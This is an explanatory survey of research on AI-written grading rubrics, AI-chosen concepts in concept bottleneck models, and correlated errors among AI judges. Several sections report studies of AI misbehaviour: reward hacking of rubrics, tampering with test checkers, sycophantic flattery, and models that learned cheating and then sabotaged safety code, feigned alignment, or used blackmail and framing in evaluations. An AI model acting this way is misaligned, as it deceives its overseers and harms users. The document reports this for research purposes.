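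*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces an extreme example of this, a rubric from the same medical collection. The question asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers, and one sentence would answer it. The rubric's 16 criteria require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. Two criteria ask for focus or brevity, but a long answer can satisfy the brevity criterion by opening with a short sentence.

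During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that those meeting more presence-based criteria were longer and contained more incorrect claims. The proportion of claims that were incorrect was no higher, so the rubric seems to have increased errors by leading the model to make many more claims.

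This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain the model on a better-balanced rubric. AI authorship also can't fully explain the imbalance, since physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics and 76.1% of the weight in those is presence-based. When the researchers repeated the comparison with HealthBench prompts and rubrics, the two methods gave opposite winners in the same way on 33% of prompts, down from 70%, and the fall in overall quality shrank from 1.02 to 0.24. These results fit the explanation, though the prompts changed along with the rubrics.

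The results also call for caution because each setting had only one training run, and the comparison with and without rubrics used only the 7-billion-parameter trainee. The reference judges were models, though on a separate set of answers they agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. Still, a developer who watched only the rubric score would have concluded that this training had worked.

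### Rubrics that reward a wrong answer

An author model can also write a mistake into the rubric. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave author models questions that the supplied evidence couldn't settle. One question called for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, so the honest answer was that nobody could calculate the probability from it. A rubric by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as though a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer giving 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

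To look for such cases systematically, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and write the highest-scoring answer it could. They counted a rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as well as an honest one and a checking model found that the answer broke that question's rules for honesty, for example by making a claim the evidence didn't support. Across 150 questions, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On a harder set of 45 questions, it ranged from 36% to 98%, but rubrics written from a description of the catch in each question were never exploited, so an author that knew what to look for could make these tasks gradable.

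The exploitation rates are unreliable. Three versions of the checking model gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores. The attacker could also read the rubric. A model in training normally can't, but it gets thousands of attempts. The study involved no training, so it shows that the loopholes exist but not how often a model would find them during training.

### Attacking the rubric before training

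If a strong model can find loopholes, a developer can use such a model to close them in advance. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary AI-written rubric and has an attacker write an answer that passes every criterion but contains a serious defect. A separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

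In a simple example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. The attacker names Paris but places it in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checks the geography.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Rubrics written directly from the prompt were 70.1% accurate at identifying the better answer, compared with 74.0% for those from the best rival method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. The gain depended on the attacker deliberately writing a bad answer. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote a compliant answer without trying to make it bad. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the repairs mostly improved existing criteria rather than adding new ones.

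The team then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a rival method's rubrics had a slightly higher raw win rate than the model trained on the repaired rubrics, 40.0% against 39.6%. After a correction for length, the model trained on the repaired rubrics led by 33.6% to 31.9%. This suggests that the rival's model owed more of its success to long answers, a possible sign of reward hacking. The evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't track the training reward against a stronger judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

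The method uses the same language model as attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer, so it can improve the rubric only when that model detects a fault. *Rubricon* has the same weakness. The model would probably catch the missing fluids in the cholera example, but not an error that it would make itself.

 

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes a share of the rubric's criteria from the score, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt so that the answers stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time.

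Suppose an answer leads the others by 4 points, and each criterion has a 50% chance of counting. Its expected lead falls to 2, whether the 4 points come from one criterion or from four criteria worth 1 point each. The variance of the lead is $f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2$, where $f$ is the dropout rate and $w_k$ is the number of points from criterion $k$. That is $0.25 \times 16 = 4$ with one criterion but only $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ with four. An answer that relies on a single criterion therefore gives training a noisier signal. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

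They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on *RubricHub* rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate test prompts. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

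| Trainee and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout mostly slows the decline. The best scores during training were similar with and without it, and the largest science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, versus 21.5 without dropout. A developer who could consult the stronger judge regularly might do about as well without dropout by stopping training at the peak.

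The medical gains may also be partly luck. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but the researchers repeated the 4B medical run with half the criteria dropped. The second run scored 23.1%, no better than the 23.2% without dropout. The 8B model's science gains are large enough to be more convincing.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when two of them reward nearly the same thing, because one often remains when the other is dropped. If each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. None of this helps with a criterion the author model never wrote, because it is already missing at every step.

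### Requiring evidence for each criterion

Other remedies are meant to stop the judge from giving credit for things the answer doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

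To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers to delete the content required by a criterion that had been credited. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, those rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference to the verdict.

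A single scoring mistake can reverse what the trainee learns. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, but the last score includes 0.2 for something the answer doesn't contain. Training reinforces that answer because its score is above the average of 0.5. With the correct score of 0.4, it would be below the new average of 0.45, and training would discourage it.

In *MetaRubric*, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. The system also trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, such as the patient's age, and rewards answers that a small model can use to answer factual questions about the case. Between stages of training, it rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria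 that the model being trained often fails.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, the full method beat standard training by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three small models. This comparison favors the method, because other training algorithms without its changes to the reward came within 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points of the full method. Each result comes from one run. The study also provides little evidence about AI-written rubrics in text-based medicine, because its HealthBench rubrics started from physicians' criteria and its PubMedQA rubrics started from a template containing the correct label.

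When a criterion has a definite answer, a program can do part of the judge's work. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a language model to extract a value from the trainee's answer, such as a time or a position in an image, and a program to compare it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. The whole rubric method raised average scores on 15 image-based benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with checking only the final result. But a program can't easily decide whether a reply to a worried patient asks the right question.

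Fan and Yoon also tested whether the reworded and reweighted rubrics were simply better specifications. They trained a new copy of one model on the final rubrics, without further changes, and it scored 9.0% for accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for standard training. The revisions seem to have helped because they addressed the mistakes the trainee was making at the time, which a new trainee had not yet made.

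## How sound are concept sets written by language models?

A rubric shapes a model only during training, but a concept set stays in the finished model, which uses it for every decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard design. One part of the model, $g$, scores an image $x$ on a list of named concepts. A second part, $f$, makes the decision from those scores alone, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$.

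Koh and colleagues built one such model to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and another to identify 200 species of bird, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score and the grade will change with it. The bottleneck reduces accuracy only slightly. The best version misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary model.

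People chose these concepts and labelled the images with them. Because that is expensive, developers now often have a language model choose the concepts and a second model label the images.

### Two woodpeckers

Suppose a model has to tell apart three North American woodpeckers using three concepts:

| Species | White stripe down the back | Red crest | Bill about as long as the head |
|---|---|---|---|
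| Downy woodpecker | yes | no | no |
| Hairy woodpecker | yes | no | yes |
| Pileated woodpecker | no | yes | yes |

Each species has a different row, so a model that scores the concepts correctly can identify all three. If the author model forgets the bill, the downy and the hairy both become "yes, no", and $f$ has to give them the same answer. The best accuracy that a set of true concept values $c$ can support is

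$$A^* = \sum_{c} \max_{y} P(c, y)$$

where $P(c,y)$ is the share of images that have concept values $c$ and belong to species $y$. For each combination of values, the model can do no better than guess the most common species. If the three woodpeckers are equally common, $A^*$ falls from 100% to 67% without the bill, and no amount of training can raise it.

### How interviewers found the missing distinction

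Some builders of expert systems used the repertory grid, a method well suited to finding such gaps. The psychologist George Kelly had devised it to learn how patients saw the people in their lives without asking them outright. The interviewer presents three items and asks how two are alike and differ from the third. A birdwatcher shown these woodpeckers might say that the downy and the hairy have a striped back and the pileated doesn't. The interviewer turns that answer into a scale, has the birdwatcher rate every bird on it, and moves on to another three. If two birds get nearly the same ratings on every scale, the interviewer can ask what separates them.

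Software later took over much of the interviewing. Boose's *Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise* describes a program that questioned an expert, analysed the answers and produced a first working system in about two hours. It could also list conflicts in the expert's methods for the expert to explore. Shaw and Gaines's *KITTEN* (1987) added entailment analysis, which looks for ratings that imply one another. For example, every bird with a red crest in the woodpecker grid lacks the white stripe. The analysis can suggest a rule from this pattern, but it takes someone who knows more birds to recognise the pattern as an accident of having only three in the grid.

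### Asking a language model for the list

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-3 instead of an expert to write the concept set. For each class, they asked for the most important features for recognising it, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers.

Five filters then removed concepts that were longer than 30 characters, were too similar to a class name, nearly duplicated another concept, didn't seem to appear in the training images, or couldn't be scored reliably enough by the model after training. The last two filters and the labelling used CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase matches an image, and nobody checked whether a particular image contained the concept. The researchers trained each concept's score to rise and fall with CLIP's across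 the training images, and dropped the concept if the two didn't agree closely enough.

This produced 211 concepts for the birds and 4,505 for ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Accuracy on the birds was 74.3%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary model. On ImageNet it was 72.0%, compared with 76.1%.

None of the five filters checks whether the remaining concepts are still enough to distinguish the classes. Each prompt also covers only one class, not how it differs from the others. A language model could easily write accurate lists for the downy woodpecker and the hairy woodpecker that both omit the bill, which helps distinguish the two species.

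LaBo ("language in a bottle"), also from 2023, uses CLIP's scores directly, without training a separate part of the model to predict them. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, note that lists from language models can run to ten thousand concepts. Even after filtering, some concepts are irrelevant or not visible in an image, and these can still affect decisions.

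The method for writing concepts has changed little with newer language models. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to chest X-rays, using GPT-4o and similar filters. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 with two of the original three prompts and the same 30-character limit.

### Random words as a control

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether high accuracy shows that generated concepts are good. They studied a related method, in which CLIP compares an image with phrases such as "waffle, which has a round shape" and averages the results for each class. GPT-3 had written the descriptions, and some were poor, such as "webbed feet" for Peking duck, the dish. The researchers replaced the descriptions with random words and characters and called the result WaffleCLIP.

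| What follows the class name | Average accuracy on eight datasets | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% | 51.28% |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56% | 52.47% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% | 52.38% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of another class | 55.03% | 52.52% |

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over many phrasings, regardless of their meaning. For birds, descriptions of the wrong species worked as well as descriptions of the right one.

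But the average in the last row is lower than with no description, so the content does affect CLIP's accuracy. Adding the descriptions to random words raised accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21% when the phrase also included a general category such as "food".

WaffleCLIP shows that an improvement in accuracy is weak evidence that the descriptions helped until someone has tried meaningless ones in their place. It doesn't show that random words would make an adequate concept set, because every phrase still includes the class name, which CLIP can already match to images fairly well. A concept bottleneck makes its final decision without the class name.

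### Good answers from badly labelled concepts

To examine the labelling, Debole and colleagues gave several models the experts' own list of concepts and compared the models' labels with the experts'. On birds, the model Grounding DINO had 97% precision (how often its labels were right) and 90% recall (how many of the experts' labels it found), while CLIP had 53% and 58%. On computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes, CLIP was the best of the three models tested, with about 30% on both measures. These models can surely recognise red, so the researchers suspect that the drawings were too unlike the photographs the models were trained on. The researchers used fairly small models and expect larger ones to do better.

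A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, compared the quality of the decisions with the quality of the concepts. Both figures in each cell are F1 scores, with the decision first and the concepts second:

| Images | Experts label everything | Label-free model | Experts label 340 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.91 |
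| Celebrity faces | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.69 |
| Birds | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| Skin lesions | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

On birds, the label-free model identifies species almost as well as the model with expert labels, but its concept scores are far worse. A developer who looked only at the species identifications would hardly see a difference between the two models.

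The last column shows results for a statistical method that extends the experts' labels from 340 images to others that CLIP represents as similar. Labelling these few hundred images recovers much of the lost performance, including on skin lesions, where the label-free model did badly at both tasks. On birds, though, a model labelled by Grounding DINO scored 0.79 on its concepts with no expert labels, so how much expert labels help depends on how good the automatic ones are.

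All these comparisons used the experts' list because researchers need true values to measure against. They show how well models apply concepts, but provide little evidence of how well a language model chooses them.

### Leakage

A model can reach good decisions through bad concepts because a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

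$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ is the model's score for it, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage means the score reveals more about the answer than the concept's true value does.

Without the bill concept, the woodpecker model might score "white stripe" at 0.95 for hairy woodpeckers and 0.85 for downy ones, because its scoring has picked up some other difference between the birds. The final part of the model can then classify scores above 0.9 as hairy and scores from 0.5 to 0.9 as downy. Accuracy returns to 100%, with no sign that a concept is missing. If a birdwatcher then confirms that a downy has a white stripe and sets its score to 1, the model classifies it as a hairy.

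Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, produced this effect with pictures of fictional robots. The robots belong to two equally common types, and the researchers wrote the rule linking body parts to type, so they knew every true value. They measured accuracy before and after correcting all the concepts. An ordinary model without concepts was 88% accurate.

| Concept set | Before correction | After correction |
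|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts that people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Giving the two automated models correct information made them less accurate. To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's own scores to yes or no, without correcting any of them. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models had been relying on the exact values of the scores.

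The table also suggests that the language model's choice of concepts may not have been the main problem. Accuracy with the list that people would write fell even further once CLIP had labelled the concepts. When a second language model made the corrections to the first model's set, accuracy dropped to 41.1%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Rounding every score before the decision, as models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do, would stop the trick with 0.85 and 0.95, but a rounded score can still be based on the wrong evidence. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found this problem in the standard bird dataset, where people wrote the concepts. The usual labels give every bird of a species the same list of concepts, even if its legs or tail are outside the picture,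 so a model can recognise the species first and infer the concepts from it.

To test how well the concepts alone can identify a bird's species, the researchers trained classifiers on the true concept labels for each image. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, because only one annotator labelled each image and there were many mistakes. But when the researchers let each concept score depend on only a small patch of the image, the accuracy achievable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often came from the bird's head, which is a good guide to its species. In another widely used design, blurring the body part that a concept names barely changed the concept's score, although it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

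Leakage isn't peculiar to AI-written concepts, since models trained with expert labels also leak. Debole and colleagues measured leakage by predicting the answer from the concepts, once with the model's scores and once with the true values. They started with the concepts that should help least and gradually added more useful ones. Their measure averages the advantage of the model's scores, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. On celebrity faces, it was 0.41 for the model with expert labels, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.92 for the one that used Grounding DINO. On birds, the model with expert labels leaked most, at 0.10. If the bird labels were the usual ones, the true values already revealed much about the species, which would leave the scores little room to do better.

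Some researchers defend leakage. Their argument, as Saralajew and colleagues summarise it, is that a model with an incomplete concept set may need some leakage to be accurate. This is reasonable if the aim is to identify bird species, but it is a poor defence if the developer wrote the concept set to control what the model bases its decisions on, because the model is then using information outside that set.

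Preventing leakage would not add the missing concept. In the robot experiment, the list that people would write from a sample covered only six of the ten kinds of foot. With every listed concept corrected, the model was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar ones. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three designs that let extra information from the image reach the decision, but none beat the ordinary model, even with perfect corrections.

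## How does an unnoticed error spread, and would a second AI catch it?

An author model writing a rubric for the toddler with vomiting and diarrhoea might add the criterion "Advises giving the child no food for the first 24 hours". Doctors once gave this advice routinely, but current guidelines favour resuming feeding early. Plenty of older text recommends the fast, so a language model could easily have learned it. The criterion is clear, easy for a judge to apply, and consistent with the rest of the rubric. A paediatrician would spot the mistake, but a developer with tens of thousands of rubrics may never show this one to a paediatrician.

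### From the rubric to the trainee's habits

A good judge makes this error worse, because it reliably rewards answers that recommend the fast. Running the judge again is unlikely to catch it. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged proposed software fixes five times against each of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave the same verdict all five times on 98 of them. The paper rightly counts this consistency as a strength, but the criterion about food would probably get equally consistent verdicts, since it leaves the judge little to interpret.

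A developer could also look for criteria with unusual pass rates. If hardly any answers recommend a fast, the criterion requiring one may be wrong. But pass rates also vary for other reasons, including how easy a criterion is to pass. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a judge's verdicts better than chance from the rubric's wording alone. The warning sign also fades during training, because the trainee learns to recommend the fast and the pass rate rises.

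One criterion on one prompt has little effect. But if the author model wrongly treats fasting as good advice for stomach illness, it will probably write similar criteria for other questions about stomach illness, and training will reward the trainee for the same advice each time. By the end of training, the trainee will give that advice habitually, and deleting the criterion won't change that.

The training reward rises as the trainee learns the bad advice, so it can't reveal the error. A test written by physicians could, if it happens to include feeding during a stomach illness. A test graded by another language model is less dependable, because it catches some faults and misses others. When Wang and colleagues planted a bonus for self-praise in an instruction-following run, the trainee scored 23.7 on a separate test of that skill, compared with 33.3 after the same training without the bonus.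 But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the flawed training gave the higher score, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the grader favored the habits the trainee had picked up. In the medical run with the same bonus, the Arena-Hard score did fall, to 8.5 from 10.6.

OpenAI discovered a reward error only after release. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the model had started flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. The following month it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed to have weakened the reward that limited flattery. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

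That error came from people's ratings, not an AI-written rubric, but the rubric error would face much the same tests. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because flattery is easy to notice and a huge number of people were using the model. Bad advice about feeding a sick toddler would come up far less often, and most parents who received it wouldn't know it was wrong.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

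A faulty specification can also teach a model much broader misbehavior than giving a wrong answer. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew it could exploit. The model learned to cheat, and it also started doing things that no test had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

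Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted that the model could pass anyway by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning whatever the tests expected. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating nearly all the time by the end.

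The researchers then measured misbehaviour in situations unrelated to these problems. Their overall score averages ten measures. Eight come from an automated audit, one records whether the model uses blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and one records whether it frames a human colleague to expand its own role. Runs where the model learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misbehaviour rose as the cheating began. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or when the model was trained on a repaired version of the tasks.

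In another set of runs, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still cheated, but its misbehaviour score was close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the wider damage depends on the model treating cheating as wrong. The point isn't settled, because Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no benefit from such instructions.

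If that explanation is right, the criterion about food is unlikely to cause wider misbehaviour, because meeting it wouldn't look like cheating to the trainee. A test that a program can pass only by cheating is more dangerous, and so is a rubric that rewards an answer for saying it checked a source when the trainee has no way to check one. Both studies also told the model how to cheat, so they don't show how often an accidental error would have the same result.

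Interviewing the model may not reveal the problem. Jose and Stastny trained some copies of a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These copies then spoke favourably of it on every evaluation, even under hostile questioning, so the documents appeared to have worked. But after the same reinforcement learning, they misbehaved more than the other copies, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

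### From one model to the next

Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers, a process called *distillation*. If those answers recommend the fast, the new model can learn the advice even if its developers have never seen the rubric.

A small number of bad examples may be enough to spread an error. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a task in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the code that checks the solution, so they could always tell a real success from a false one. When just 1% of the distillation examples contained tampering, the new model learned to tamper. The habit resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

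Reading the examples beforehand might catch this, but the reader would need a large sample. If 1% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of them ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$), and a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance. The reader also has to recognise a bad example, which is easy with tampering and much harder with outdated medical advice.

In some experiments, one model passed a trait to another through training examples in which a reader could find no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. They instructed one model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it sometimes acquired the trait. This happened when the two models had the same starting point, but generally not when they were built on different base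 models.

It is unclear how much subliminal learning matters for ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, but the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's models. Subliminal learning seems most plausible when a company distills one version of its model into the next. For an error like the fast, though, direct copying is the bigger worry, because the bad advice is in the answers the next model learns from.

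An error can also survive because a later model does the grading. Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) called a judge model's tendency to favour models trained on data written by the judge or a closely related model *preference leakage*. If one company's models write the rubric, judge the training and grade the final test, a mistake they share will look like a success at every stage.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a related bias using multiple-choice questions with known answers. The study used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company. The judges also understated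 the accuracy of models better than themselves. In training, a judge like this would penalise a trainee for correctly answering a question that the judge had got wrong.

### Programs that failed together

An obvious remedy is to have a different model review the work. Software engineers had a similar idea in the 1970s called *N-version programming*, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the versions vote on each result. If the versions' mistakes are independent, two will rarely be wrong at the same time. The method was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again.

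*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether mistakes in separately written programs are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a version that had already survived several million tests.

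Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one programmer checked for 0 degrees but forgot 180. They had found the same part of the problem easy to get wrong, and the mistake didn't come from the specification or from copying one another.

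Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The researchers thought the method could still improve reliability, but by less than the assumption of independence predicts, and they warned that their result might not apply to other programs.

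Voting also can't be relied on to catch an error in the specification. All 27 programmers worked from one document, which the researchers had already corrected using experience from an earlier experiment. Every program that followed it faithfully would have repeated any mistake it still contained. Similarly, a panel of judges that reads the criterion about food will correctly agree that an answer meets it. A second model has to review the criterion itself to catch the error.

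### How many errors would a reviewer leave?

Suppose an author model writes 1,000 criteria and 80 of them are wrong. A second model, which also makes mistakes 8% of the time, marks each criterion as right or wrong. If its mistakes are independent of the author's, it will approve about 6 of the 80 wrong criteria. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the author, it will approve all 80.

Real cases fall in between. If the two models are wrong at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

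$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide realistic values for the correlation between AI models' errors. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs where the correct choice was known. Each of these frontier models was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A group of smaller open models was right 66% of the time, but the correlation between their errors and the frontier models' errors was 0.07.

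With these figures, the review would turn out as follows:

| Second model | Bad criteria left, out of 80 | Good criteria wrongly rejected, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 6 | 74 |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 48 | 32 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 36 | 304 |
| Same false beliefs as the author | 80 | 0 |

A frontier reviewer that is 92% accurate would therefore catch only 32 of the 80 errors. The weaker model would catch 44, because it misses different errors, but it would also reject about a third of the good criteria. Somebody would then have to check nearly 350 rejections to find the 44 real errors.

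This is an illustration, because the figures come from comparing answers and a model might do better or worse at reviewing criteria. The test itself may also have produced some of the correlation. If the answer key is wrong on a question, every judge that gets the question right appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the answer key barely changed the correlation for their open models. But frontier models make so few mistakes that a few errors in the key could account for a larger share of them.

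### Larger and more varied panels

Adding more reviewers gives diminishing returns. A standard formula converts $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For the three frontier judges, this is $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.56)$, or about 1.4. Ten judges made from five open models, each prompted in two ways, had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This number measures how much information a panel's average contains, but doesn't directly predict how often its majority will be right.

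*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%.

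All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The models were mostly older, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some answers counted as errors are really minority opinions. But a developer who treats unanimity as near-certainty would still be badly overconfident about what the typical reader thinks.

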